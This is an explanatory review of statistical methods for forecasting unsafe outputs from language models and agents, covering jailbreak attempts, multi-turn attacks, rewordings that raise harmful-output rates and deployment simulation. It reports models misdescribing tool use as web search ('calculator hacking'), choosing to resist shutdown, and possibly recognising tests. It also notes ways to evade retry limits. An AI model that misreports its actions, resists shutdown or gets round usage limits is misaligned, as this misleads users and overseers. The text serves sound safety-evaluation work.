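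For the square-root rule, the formula guarantees coverage of only about 86% in this experiment, at 90% confidence. The observed coverage was much closer to the target, as the small standard error suggests. All five runs used the same split of the prompts, so they show the randomness of the sampling better than they show how the result would change with other calibration prompts. On the artificial data, the researchers repeated the experiment with 20 different splits and got closely matching results.

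The test prompts came from the same set as the calibration prompts, as the guarantee requires. People who use the model may write different kinds of prompts. Suppose nine in ten calibration prompts are ordinary and the bound fails for 5% of them, while one in ten is hostile and the bound fails for 55%. The bound then fails for 10% of prompts overall. If half the prompts in use are hostile, the failure rate rises to 30%, even with the same model and bounds.

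If the tester knows how much more or less common each kind of prompt is in use than in the calibration set, they can reweight the calibration prompts, much as Candès and colleagues reweight patients. Reweighting is harder when the mixture of prompts keeps changing or when attackers look for prompts whose bounds are too high. The tester should also recalibrate after each update to the language model. Davidov and colleagues leave recalibration for changing prompts to future work, as well as finding a better way to divide the training budget.

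The real-data test also doesn't show how well the method works on large chat models that refuse most harmful requests. The test used a model of 1 billion parameters to complete sentences from a toxicity benchmark, which produces far more unsafe outputs than such a chat model would. When unsafe outputs are rarer, more training prompts have none, the predictions are based on fewer unsafe outputs, and more ideal bounds lie above M. The coverage guarantee would still hold, but many prompts might get the same bound.

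Other researchers have applied survival analysis to related failures in conversations. *Time-To-Inconsistency* applies standard survival models, such as Cox regression, to 36,951 conversation turns to study how long nine language models stay consistent under adversarial pressure. Topol (2026) treats the time to a successful jailbreak as a survival time and compares three models in a preliminary study. Both analyse how risk develops as a conversation or an attack continues, but neither provides a calibrated lower bound for an untested prompt.

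## When attempts depend on one another

The formula for a fixed p does not give the risk when each attempt changes the conditions for the next, such as when a user rewords a request after a refusal. A model in a conversation also reads its own earlier replies before writing a new one. An agent (a model that can use tools such as a browser or a file system) may save a file during one attempt and find it during the next.

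A tester can still calculate the risk by knowing the hazard at every turn, which is the chance that the next output is unsafe given that all earlier ones were safe. The average hazard doesn't show how the hazard changes from turn to turn. Over ten turns, it is 5.5% for a system whose hazard rises steadily from 1% to 10%, for one whose hazard falls steadily from 10% to 1%, and for one whose hazard stays at 5.5%.

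| Chance of an unsafe output by | Rising hazard | Constant hazard | Falling hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 3 | 5.9% | 15.6% | 24.7% |
| Turn 5 | 14.2% | 24.6% | 34.1% |
| Turn 10 | 43.5% | 43.2% | 43.5% |

The systems with rising and falling hazards have the same risk after ten turns because both figures come from multiplying the same ten numbers. But if most conversations last three turns, the system with the falling hazard is about four times as risky.

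A rising hazard is also better evidence of dependence than a falling one. Pooling prompts with different fixed risks makes the hazard fall, as an earlier example showed, but never makes it rise. If the hazard rises by more than chance would explain, and conversations don't end early for reasons related to risk, the risk must grow within at least some conversations.

### A survival curve by hand

The Kaplan-Meier curve estimates the share of conversations that have produced no unsafe output by each turn. It uses every conversation for as long as the tester observed it. Suppose a tester follows eight conversations for up to ten turns. Four produce their first unsafe output, at turns 2, 4, 4 and 7. Two users leave after three and five safe turns. The last two conversations reach turn 10 with no unsafe output.

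At each turn where a conversation produces its first unsafe output, the tester calculates what share of the conversations still running stayed safe. Multiplying these shares together gives the curve.

| Turn | Conversations still running | First unsafe outputs | Share staying safe at this turn | Share safe so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 87.5% |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 4/6 | 58.3% |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 38.9% |

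Only six conversations are still running at turn 4, because one has failed and one user has left. The estimated risk over ten turns is 61%. Counting the two conversations that users left early as safe for all ten turns would give 50%, and excluding them would give 67%. With so few conversations, the estimate is very uncertain. The standard 95% interval, based on Greenwood's variance formula, runs from 28% to 94%.

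If the two users left because the model kept refusing firmly, their later risk was probably lower than that of the users who stayed, so 61% is too high.

In *SaFeR-Steer*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) used Kaplan-Meier curves to evaluate safety training for models that read both images and text. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, on conversations in which the simulated user adapted to the model's replies. A judge scored the safety of each reply from −3 to 3. They counted a conversation as failed at its first score below 2 and stopped observing after ten turns. On all five test sets, the trained models' curves stayed above the original models' curves, which often fell below 50%.

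The survival curves show failures that the paper's main score can miss. A conversation meets that score's safety requirement if its replies average at least 2.8. A conversation with nine replies scoring 3 and one scoring 1 averages exactly 2.8, so it passes, but the survival curve counts it as a failure.

The test conversations ran from 1 turn to the limit of 10, with an average of 6.3, and risks appeared at different points after a safe opening. A short conversation may therefore have already passed its most dangerous turn when it ends. The curve is nevertheless calculated as if short conversations, had they continued, would have faced the same risk as the longer ones.

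### Counting attempts instead of turns

In *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), Talokar, Tarun and colleagues measured how many attempts an automated attacker needed before an agent completed a harmful task. They used 44 tasks with four wordings each, or 176 cases, and stopped at the first success or after ten attempts. Each attempt was a new conversation in which the attacker adapted to the agent's replies. A conversation could last up to ten turns, so a success on the third attempt could take up to 30 turns in total.

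In English, the share of cases with a success within ten attempts ranged from about 29% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to about 85% for Qwen3-Next. No case was censored before the tenth attempt, so the Kaplan-Meier curve is the share of cases without a success after each attempt. The curve's confidence intervals treat all 176 cases as independent, although the four wordings of a task will often succeed or fail together. If they always did, the true standard errors would be twice as large.

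Talokar and colleagues also summarize each curve in one number by adding up the share of cases with a success by attempt 1, by attempt 2 and so on up to attempt 10. The total is 10 if every first attempt succeeds and 0 if no attempt does. If we treat the earlier hazards as per attempt instead of per turn, the total is 1.9 for the rising sequence and 3.2 for the falling one, although their final risks are equal.

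### Hazard models and hazard ratios

A survival curve shows when failures happen. To find out what makes them more likely, a tester can fit a discrete-time hazard model. The data have one row for each turn of each conversation, up to the first unsafe output or the end of observation. The eight conversations above would give 45 rows, four of them marked unsafe. A logistic regression then estimates the hazard at turn j:

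ln(h(j) / (1 − h(j))) = a_j + b × x

Here x is a characteristic of the turn, such as whether the user has just reworded the request (1 if so, 0 if not). a_j sets the level of risk at turn j, and b measures the effect of x. If b is 0.69, rewording doubles the odds of an unsafe output, which raises a hazard from 4% to 7.7%. Without x, the estimated hazards at turns 2, 4 and 7 are 1/8, 2/6 and 1/3, the same fractions that produced the survival curve.

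A Cox model multiplies the hazard itself:

h(j) = h0(j) × e^(b × x)

The baseline hazard h0 can take any shape over time. The factor e^b is the hazard ratio. A ratio of 2 doubles the hazard, whether from 4% to 8% at one turn or from 10% to 20% at another. Under the proportional-hazards assumption, this ratio is the same at every turn.

The rising and falling systems strongly violate this assumption. The falling system's hazard is ten times the rising system's at turn 1 and one tenth of it at turn 10. A Cox model fitted to many ten-turn conversations from both would give a single ratio of about 1.2, making the two systems look almost alike.

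Talokar and colleagues used a Cox model to compare attacks in six other languages with attacks in English on three agents. They gave each task its own baseline, so that differences in difficulty between tasks would not distort the comparison. Five of the 18 intervals for the hazard ratio exclude 1:

| Agent | Language | 95% interval for the hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | Hindi | 0.62 to 0.98 |
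| Qwen3-Next | Telugu | 0.44 to 0.74 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | French | 1.04 to 1.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Ukrainian | 1.11 to 1.79 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Urdu | 1.18 to 2.08 |

Chance alone would produce about one such interval in 18. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only Telugu on Qwen3-Next and Urdu on Gemini 3 Flash would still stand out. These results don't support a general rule that agents are easier to misuse in languages with less training data, although earlier studies found this for chatbots.

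An agent can have a low hazard ratio without refusing more often. Qwen3-Next seems to have failed more often in Hindi and Telugu largely because it used the tools imperfectly when it tried to help. If a later version used tools better, its hazard in these languages could rise even if it were no more willing to help.

The paper's main text doesn't report a check of the proportional-hazards assumption. If language mattered mostly on the first few attempts, a single hazard ratio wouldn't show that.

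### When the ratio changes over time

*Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) does test the assumption. It measures the time to the first incorrect answer rather than the first unsafe one, so its hazards don't directly measure the risk of harmful output. The researchers asked nine models 700 questions and kept the conversations in which the first answer was correct. They then sent up to eight messages pressing the model to change its answer, which produced 36,951 turns. They censored conversations at turn 8 if the model had never given an incorrect answer.

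The main predictors were measures of drift, or how much the user's messages differed from one another in meaning. A large change from one message to the next was associated with a much higher hazard, with a hazard ratio of about 4.7 for GPT-4o. A test based on Schoenfeld residuals gave evidence that this effect changed over time (p = 0.032 in the simpler Cox model and 0.021 in the fuller one). The evidence was stronger for the terms that let the effect of drift vary by language model (p = 0.003). The effects of message length and of total drift since the start of the conversation showed no clear change over time.

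The ratio of 4.7 is therefore an average over turns. The effect could be much larger at turn 2 than at turn 7, or the reverse, so multiplying a baseline hazard by 4.7 does not reliably predict the risk at a particular turn.

The researchers also fitted accelerated failure time models, which assume that a predictor stretches or shrinks the time to failure instead of multiplying the hazard. For GPT-4o, a large change between messages shortened the expected time to failure by about 85%. These models had an average prediction error of about 0.18, compared with 0.34 for the Cox models, where 0 is perfect.

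That advantage may be partly artificial. The accelerated models use one summary of drift for each conversation. If the summary includes all turns up to the failure, longer conversations have more time to build up drift, so high total drift would predict long survival even if it had no protective effect. One of the models also has an error of 0.000 at turn 8, which is hard to believe for a real forecast when 52 of the 140 test conversations lasted to the end. This suggests that the predictors or the scoring used information about how long each conversation lasted.

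### Certifying a defined distribution of conversations

A tester can avoid modelling the dependence between turns by counting whole conversations. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, defined random procedures for choosing a user's messages and drew 50 conversations from each. A judge recorded whether each conversation produced a catastrophic response, and the Clopper-Pearson formula gave 95% confidence limits on the probability of such a response.

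Each conversation counts once, so its turns can depend on one another in any way. The formula requires only that the conversations be independent draws from the same procedure. *Lumos* (2025) builds this requirement into a programming language. The tester writes the procedure as a program, and the software draws independent samples from it and calculates the limits.

Wang and colleagues tested six models on 68 scenarios involving cybercrime or chemical and biological harm. For each scenario, they built a pool of 100 related messages and used four procedures to choose which ones to send. One picked messages at random and sometimes added a jailbreak. Two followed chains of related messages, and one of these two ended close to the harmful request. The fourth took the model's refusals into account when choosing the next message.

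For DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, the median lower limit under random selection was 72%, which is strong evidence of a high risk. Evidence of a low risk is much weaker, because even a test with no catastrophic conversations in 50 has an upper limit of 7.1%. Bringing the upper limit below 0.1% would take about 3,700 conversations without a catastrophic response for each scenario and procedure.

The limits cover chance variation in which conversations the tester drew. They don't cover mistakes by the judge, messages outside the pool or a later version of the model. Each limit applies to one scenario, but the published figures are medians across scenarios, and the median of a set of 95% limits is not itself a 95% limit. The certificate also gives no information about T within a conversation, because a catastrophic response at turn 1 counts the same as one at the last turn.

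For Claude Sonnet 4 on cybercrime, the results depended heavily on the procedure. Under random selection, the median lower and upper limits were 2.8% and 20.5%, which corresponds to four or five catastrophic conversations in 50. When the chain had to end close to the harmful request, the limits were 19.5% and 46.7%, or 16 in 50. A certificate for the random procedure would badly understate the risk from a user who followed a chain ending close to the harmful request.

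### Calibrated bounds and users who change their approach

Like these certificates, the calibrated lower bound of Davidov and colleagues allows any dependence among the outputs in a sequence, as long as the calibration sequences and the new ones come from the same process.

Suppose every calibration conversation follows the rising hazard from the start of this section. The highest bound with at least 90% coverage is 5, because 90.3% of conversations get through the first four turns safely. A tester who ignored the order and used the average hazard of 5.5% would set the bound at 2, which is valid but lower than necessary. The claim about dependence therefore holds here, and calibrating on complete sequences gives a tighter bound.

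Now suppose users find an approach that produces the falling hazard. Only 70% of their conversations stay safe through the first four turns, so a bound meant to hold 90% of the time fails for 30% of them. The average hazard and the ten-turn risk are the same as before, so a tester who monitored only those two figures would not notice the change.

The guarantee can still hold when users reword requests after a refusal, provided that users in the calibration data reword them in the same way as later users. The refusal-based procedure of Wang and colleagues meets this condition because its rule for reacting to refusals stays fixed. The guarantee fails if users start reacting to refusals differently after calibration, for example because a new technique spreads online.

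Talokar and colleagues kept the same target agent but replaced the model that planned the attempts, Gemini 3 Pro, with the smaller Qwen3.5-27B. The average score for harmful task completion fell from 70.2% to 58.8%. A time to first jailbreak measured with the weaker planner would probably overestimate the time for users with the stronger one.

Users can also learn from one conversation to the next, and an agent with permanent memory can carry information between them. Conversations with the same user then depend on one another, even if each starts with an empty screen. In that case, the tester should calibrate on each user's whole history instead of separate conversations.

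A new approach is hard to detect from average coverage while few people use it. If 5% of conversations use one and the bound fails for all of them, overall coverage falls only from 90% to 85.5%. The share of conversations using the approach may grow once others learn of it.

A tester can prepare for this by calibrating separately on several known approaches and using the lowest bound for each prompt. That protects against each approach in the set, but not against a new one or a switch between approaches. Suppose the hazard at each turn depends only on the turn number and the approach in use. If a user starts with the falling sequence and switches to the rising one after turn 5, the hazards are 10%, 9%, 8%, 7% and 6%, followed by 6%, 7%, 8%, 9% and 10%. The risk over ten turns is then 57%, compared with 43.5% for either approach alone.

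## Forecasting unsafe outputs across a whole deployment

A company that releases a model may receive millions of different prompts, most of them only once or a few times. The time to first unsafe output is then measured in outputs across all users. Forecasts for the deployment estimate the aggregate risk, which is the probability that at least one output is unsafe. If the model answers n prompts once each, and its answer to prompt i is unsafe with probability p_i, this risk is 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n).

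A few prompts with a high p can account for nearly all of this risk. Suppose 99,990 of 100,000 prompts have a p of 1 in 10 million and the other ten have a p of 10%. The 99,990 prompts alone would give a risk of 1%, and the ten alone 65%. A random test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of missing all ten. A tester who missed them would forecast a risk of 1%, even if they measured p precisely for each test prompt.

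The risk can also be high when no single prompt is dangerous, as in the earlier example of a million draws at 1 in a million each. A forecast therefore has to cover both the many prompts with a small p and the few with a large p, including prompts too rare to appear in the test.

### Extending a line from the ten riskiest prompts

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, forecast these rare prompts from a test of a few hundred. Their method has five steps:

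1. Measure p for each of m test prompts.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Rank the prompts by score and keep the top ten. The prompt at rank r marks where the top r/m of prompts begins.
4. Fit a straight line between the ten scores and the logarithm of r/m.
5. Extend the line to smaller shares of prompts and convert the scores back into values of p.

The forecast for the highest p among n deployment prompts is the value at which the top 1/n begins.

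Suppose a tester measures 1,000 prompts and finds that the top 1% begins at a p of 1 in a million and the top 0.1% at 1 in 10,000. This example draws the line through these two points instead of ten to keep the arithmetic short. On this line, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the share of prompts falls tenfold, and here that factor is 13.8/9.2, or 1.5.

| Top share of prompts | −ln p | p where the share begins |
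|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.8 | 1 in a million (measured) |
| 0.1% | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 0.01% | 6.1 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| 0.001% | 4.1 | 1.7% (forecast) |

Among 100,000 deployment prompts, the highest p should therefore be around 1.7%. The second logarithm in the score keeps every forecast below 100%. A line fitted to ln p would multiply p by 100 at each step, giving 1%, then 100%, then values above 100%, which are impossible.

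To forecast the aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues simulate a deployment. They draw p for most prompts from the test results and take p for the riskiest 1/m from the line. If the line in the example held exactly for all prompts, the expected aggregate risk over 100,000 prompts would be about 12%. More than 90% of the average p would come from the riskiest 0.1% of prompts, where the tester has only one measurement.

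### Why the scores might follow a line

The justification comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Its main theorem concerns the largest of n independent draws from the same distribution. If the distribution of this maximum settles into a fixed shape as n grows, after suitable rescaling, the shape belongs to one of three families: Gumbel, Fréchet or Weibull. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores lead to the Gumbel family. For a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β, the chance of exceeding a large value x is:

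1 − exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β)) ≈ e^(−(x − μ)/β)

The logarithm of this chance is −(x − μ)/β, which is a straight line in x. That is the line the method fits.

The theorem does not determine which of the three families applies. Jones and colleagues give an intuitive argument for Gumbel, though not a proof, by analogy with training. During training, the logarithm of a model's average loss falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of computing power. Trying more prompts and keeping the most effective one is also a kind of optimization, so −ln p for the best prompt may fall in the same way.

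A Gumbel limit does not guarantee a straight line over a long range. The maximum of many draws from a normal distribution also has a Gumbel limit, but the normal distribution's tail keeps curving. Its top 1% begins 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and its top 0.1% begins at 3.09. Extending a line through those points puts the start of the top one in a million at 5.38, but the true value is 4.75. If the scores behaved like this, the forecasts would be too high, and the error would grow with the size of the deployment.

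Jones and colleagues saw an error of this kind when they used forecasts to choose between two models for writing attack prompts. The forecasts were slightly too high, more so for longer forecasts. Using them, the researchers chose the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the true probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast-based choice was right 79% of the time.

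### What counted as harmful output

To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues needed p for a very large number of prompts. They chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances, and a Claude model trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts for each. Sampling each prompt thousands of times would have cost too much, so they used three proxies for harmful output.

The main proxy is the probability that the model writes one particular sentence containing the harmful information. A single pass through the model computes it without sampling, but it leaves out every other way of conveying the same information. Another proxy is the probability of the sentence's key word, given the prompt and the words before it. This takes no more compute and gives larger values, but it represents only attacks in which the attacker can write the start of the model's reply. The last proxy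 is the share of sampled outputs that contain the key word anywhere. It is the closest of the three to the value of p that a judge would measure, though an output can include the word without being useful.

### Forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000 prompts

The main test used 100 to 1,000 evaluation prompts to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. It covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model behind each. The comparison method, a log-normal fit, assumes that the scores of all the test prompts follow a bell curve, whereas Biroli's log-normal assumes that the logarithm of p does. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

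| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p among the deployment prompts | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts with p above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, which is large for a forecast that might be used to decide whether to release a model. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If that figure and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The error fell from 2.0 with 100 test prompts to 1.3 with 1,000, while the log-normal fit barely improved.

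The line underestimated the highest p in 34% of cases, and the log-normal fit underestimated it in 72%. Jones and colleagues consider a method unbiased if it underestimates in 50% of cases. But the line forecasts the value at which the top 1/n of prompts begins, and even an exact forecast of that value would fall below the highest p among n prompts with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 63%. The line therefore leans further towards overestimating risk than a comparison with 50% suggests, which is the safer direction.

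Errors were much smaller in a test with sampled outputs. Jones and colleagues drew at least 100 outputs from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 prompts, and the average error was 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of 1.5. Using the highest p in the test set as the forecast gave an error of 0.47 powers of ten. When the highest p was below 50% in the test set but above 50% in the deployment set, the forecast exceeded 50% three times in four. That figure leaves out false alarms, where the forecast exceeded 50% but the highest p in the deployment set did not.

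This test was also easier in two ways. First, with 100 outputs per prompt, the smallest p above zero that a tester can record is 1%, so the forecast could hardly be wrong by many powers of ten. Second, the highest of many noisy measurements is usually too high. If 10,000 prompts all had a p of 1%, the highest count would probably be 6 or 7 unsafe outputs in 100. Both the forecast and the "true" value contain this kind of error, so they can agree and still overstate the highest p.

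Jones and colleagues also tested non-adversarial prompts. They generated 100,000 sets of instructions for ordinary assistants, in fields such as sales and medicine, and measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose a misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions, such as resisting a shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points with the line and 12 with the log-normal fit. When no test prompt had reached 50%, the errors were 14 and 18 points. A model's choice between two written options may differ from what it does in an open-ended task.

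### Why these are forecasts and not bounds

Unlike a statistical bound, the fitted line has no stated chance of being wrong, and Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to future work. The 34% can't replace those estimates because it describes these prompts and models and may not apply to others.

Small changes in the top few prompts can also change the forecast substantially. In the two-point example, if the top 0.1% began at 1 in 30,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for the top 0.001% would fall from 1.7% to 0.3%. Fitting ten points reduces this sensitivity but does not remove it, since another random test set would have a different top ten.

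The longest forecasts in the experiments extrapolated from 100 prompts to several hundred thousand at most, and those for the highest p stopped at 90,000. Jones and colleagues suggest that a forecast for billions of queries needs only slightly more extrapolation on the graph. But going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion queries is a factor of a million, so any curvature in the tail could cause a much larger forecasting error.

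A tester can get a valid bound by applying the rule of three across prompts. If the model answers 3,000 randomly chosen prompts once each and every output is safe, the average probability of an unsafe output is below about 0.1% at 95% confidence, however unevenly the risk is spread. That bound is far too weak for a deployment that answers millions of prompts, because it still allows about 1,000 unsafe outputs per million.

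### The same request in other words

Users rarely phrase a request exactly as a benchmark does. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate p for their 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, and found that rewording changed many of the values by several powers of ten. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated p was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. If users were equally likely to choose any of the 25 rewordings, the average p would be at least 0.76%, about 8,000 times the estimate for the original wording.

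Comparing an original request with the worst of 25 rewordings shows how widely p varies among ways of asking for the same thing. Direct sampling supports this. In 100 draws each, Phi-4 gave at least one harmful answer to 5% of the original requests and 31% of the worst rewordings, and for Qwen2.5-7B the figures were 17% and 64%. The comparison does not show that rewording usually raises the risk, because even if the original were a typical version, the worst of the 25 would be riskier about 96% of the time.

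Angell and colleagues then forecast the chance that at least one of n new prompts has a p above some threshold τ:

chance = 1 − F(τ)^n

The test set was a random 30% of the 7,725 rewordings, and the deployment set was the other 70%. F(τ) is the share of test prompts with p at or below τ. The test set reportedly gave reliable forecasts for the deployment set at several thresholds.

This task is easier than the one Jones and colleagues set out to do. The deployment set was only a little over twice the size of the test set, and almost every request appeared in both, in different wordings. The experiment therefore shows only that p can be forecast for new wordings of requests already in the test set. Assigning all 25 versions of a request to the same set would be a stricter test.

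The formula also cannot account for prompts riskier than any in the test set. If 1 in 3,000 prompts has a p above τ, a test set of about 2,300 has a 46% chance of containing none of them. When that happens, F(τ) is 1 and the forecast is zero for a deployment of any size. Yet 5,400 new prompts would have an 84% chance of containing at least one. Fitting a line to the highest values avoids this problem, and Angell and colleagues suggest that their estimates of p could replace the proxies in that method.

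### Replaying real conversations

Developers with an earlier model in use can start from real prompts instead. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI does this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They picked user messages at random from past ChatGPT conversations, deleted everything after each message and had the new model write the next reply. A GPT-5 judge checked each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or deceiving the user about tools. The forecast rate for each kind is the share of replies the judge flagged for it. After release, they ran the same judge on the new model's real replies.

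One reply per message is enough to estimate the average p and the expected aggregate risk, but not T for any one message.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026, from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files, so the rates may not apply to those uses. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in flagged replies per 100,000.

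| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 5.0 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 across the releases studied. The forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A forecast of no change would also correlate strongly, because some categories are over 20 times as common as others in every release.

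The previous model's rate is a harder baseline to beat. Williams and colleagues registered a prediction that the simulation would beat it for GPT-5.4, but the results did not support this. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average. Rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5 in 11 categories, and the simulation was closer in 8 of these. However, a developer cannot know in advance which categories will change that much, and the comparison within them favors the simulation because a forecast of no change is by definition off by at least that factor.

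The simulation correctly predicted the direction of large changes in disallowed content in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that caused earlier models to misbehave.

Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts before GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026. They replaced them in April after improving the simulation, but before looking at the observed rates. They also corrected errors in the comparison figures afterwards, so they do not treat the finding that the simulation scored better on average than the usual test as confirmed.

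The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a web search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

The same judge produced both rates, so their agreement does not show that the judge is accurate. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 50,000, each rate would rise by 2 per 100,000, which is more than the forecast for extremism.

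### When deployment prompts differ from test prompts

Every method so far assumes that the prompts in use resemble those in the test. A change among the rarest prompts can matter most. In the fitted example with 100,000 prompts, the aggregate risk would rise from 12% to about 71% if the riskiest 0.1% of prompts became ten times as common, although 99% of the traffic would look the same. Jones and colleagues did not test such shifts, and they warn that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model.

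Williams and colleagues measured how much a change in prompts affected their forecasts. They ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment and on conversations from GPT-5.2's, so that only the prompts differed. The largest error from this change was about a factor of 2.5. Most of the large forecast errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came from differences between the simulation and the live service, such as how tools behaved.

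Those results cover successive versions of one product over a few months. A new tool or a new group of users could change the prompts far more. Rates also changed within a single deployment, often by more than they did from one model to the next, so recent conversations may be a better basis for forecasts than a long history. Updates to the model's standing instructions during the same period make this hard to confirm.

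Outside researchers rarely have access to a company's user conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Its predictions were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 when using OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat simulation correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often in 64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

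A model may also behave differently if it can tell it is being tested, which would make p in the test a poor guide to p in use. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled about 5% of both real and simulated conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of those from standard evaluations. Replayed conversations seem to lack most of the obvious signs of a test.

Agents are harder to replay because their tools depend on files and services that have since changed, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools, with access to the original conversation, a copy of the code and past tool responses. They then showed a model a real run and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from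 guessing. When the model imitating the tools didn't have that information, the simulated run was chosen 11.6% of the time.

### Where the simulation loses resolution

OpenAI says the simulation cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a behaviour just below that limit would still occur nearly 5,000 times a day. A simulation of a million conversations has less than a 10% chance of containing a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations.

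Finding a new kind of misbehaviour takes more examples than measuring a known one. For about 700,000 real conversations after GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues calculated a detection threshold of about 0.003%, or 1 in 35,000. A behaviour at that rate would appear 20 times on average and almost always at least ten times. The calculation assumes that the automated audit detects any behaviour that appears ten times. The only evidence for this assumption is that the audit would have detected calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, and that behaviour was relatively common.

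Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 1 in a million replies, and 90% of the cases are in the 1% of messages that a filter marks as risky. A random sample of 200,000 messages would contain 0.2 cases on average. A sample of the same size from the risky messages alone would contain 18 on average, and multiplying the rate in that sample by 1% would give 90% of the true rate. The tester would still need to sample the other messages to estimate the remaining 10%.

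Eshra and colleagues developed their splitting method partly to fill this gap, though its estimates don't measure how often failures occur in real use. If no test prompt would lead the model to use a new feature, neither heavier sampling nor splitting can reveal a failure that depends on that feature.

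## Setting retry limits and judging a release

### How many retries to allow

The company that runs a model, the operator, can limit how often each user may send the same prompt. Suppose it accepts a risk r that a user gets at least one unsafe output. If draws are independent and p is fixed, the largest number of draws it can allow is:

k = ln(1 − r) / ln(1 − p), rounded down

With p at 1 in 1,000 and r at 1%, k is 10. The operator doesn't know p, so it should use the upper confidence limit on p from a test. After 3,000 safe outputs, that limit is just under 1 in 1,000, so k is again 10. To keep the risk at 1%, the operator needs about 300 safe test outputs for every draw it allows.

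A retry limit per user does not limit the total risk across users. If 1,000 users each draw ten outputs for this prompt, each user's risk is 1%, but the chance that at least one of them gets an unsafe output is over 99.99%. To keep the total risk at 1%, p would have to be about 1 in a million.

One person can also open many accounts. With 20, they get 200 draws and an 18% chance of an unsafe output. If the limit resets every day, a single account gets 3,650 draws a year and a 97% chance. Making users wait between attempts doesn't help much either, because attackers can run thousands of attempts in parallel, as Feng and colleagues point out.

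The operator could instead count draws per prompt across all accounts, or return a stored reply whenever someone repeats a prompt. A user can get around both measures by changing a few words, and some rewordings have a far higher p than the original. A shared count also lets the first few users exhaust the allowance for everyone else.

### Sending risky prompts to stronger checks

Davidov and colleagues suggest using their lower predictive bound to set usage limits and to pick out prompts that need stronger checks. Suppose the bounds have 90% coverage. If an operator stops one output short of each new prompt's bound, at most about 10% of the prompts will produce an unsafe output. The 90% is an average over prompts, so a particular prompt with a bound of 50 doesn't necessarily have a 90% chance of producing 49 safe outputs.

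Among a million new prompts, up to 100,000 could therefore fail before their bounds. Far fewer will if users send most prompts only once or twice. An operator who wants fewer early failures can ask for higher coverage, but the bounds shrink quickly. For a prompt with p = 1 in 1,000, the ideal bound is 106 at 90% coverage and 11 at 99%.

If the operator sends only prompts with short bounds to a stronger check, the 90% guarantee no longer applies to the remaining prompts, because the operator selected them by their bounds. To predict how many unsafe outputs will remain, the operator needs to know what share of them the routed prompts would produce without the check. Suppose the routed prompts make up 5% of all prompts but produce 80% of unsafe outputs, and the stronger check stops 90% of those. Then 28% of all unsafe outputs still reach users, 20% from prompts that skipped the check and 8%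 from prompts that went through it. The operator can estimate these shares by labelling random outputs from both groups.

Anthropic already routes prompts, but it uses classifiers instead of calibrated bounds. When its Fable 5.2 model blocks a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older model answers, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that organisations doing beneficial work in these fields can apply for Mythos, the same model with looser safeguards. The same prompt can therefore have a different T for different users.

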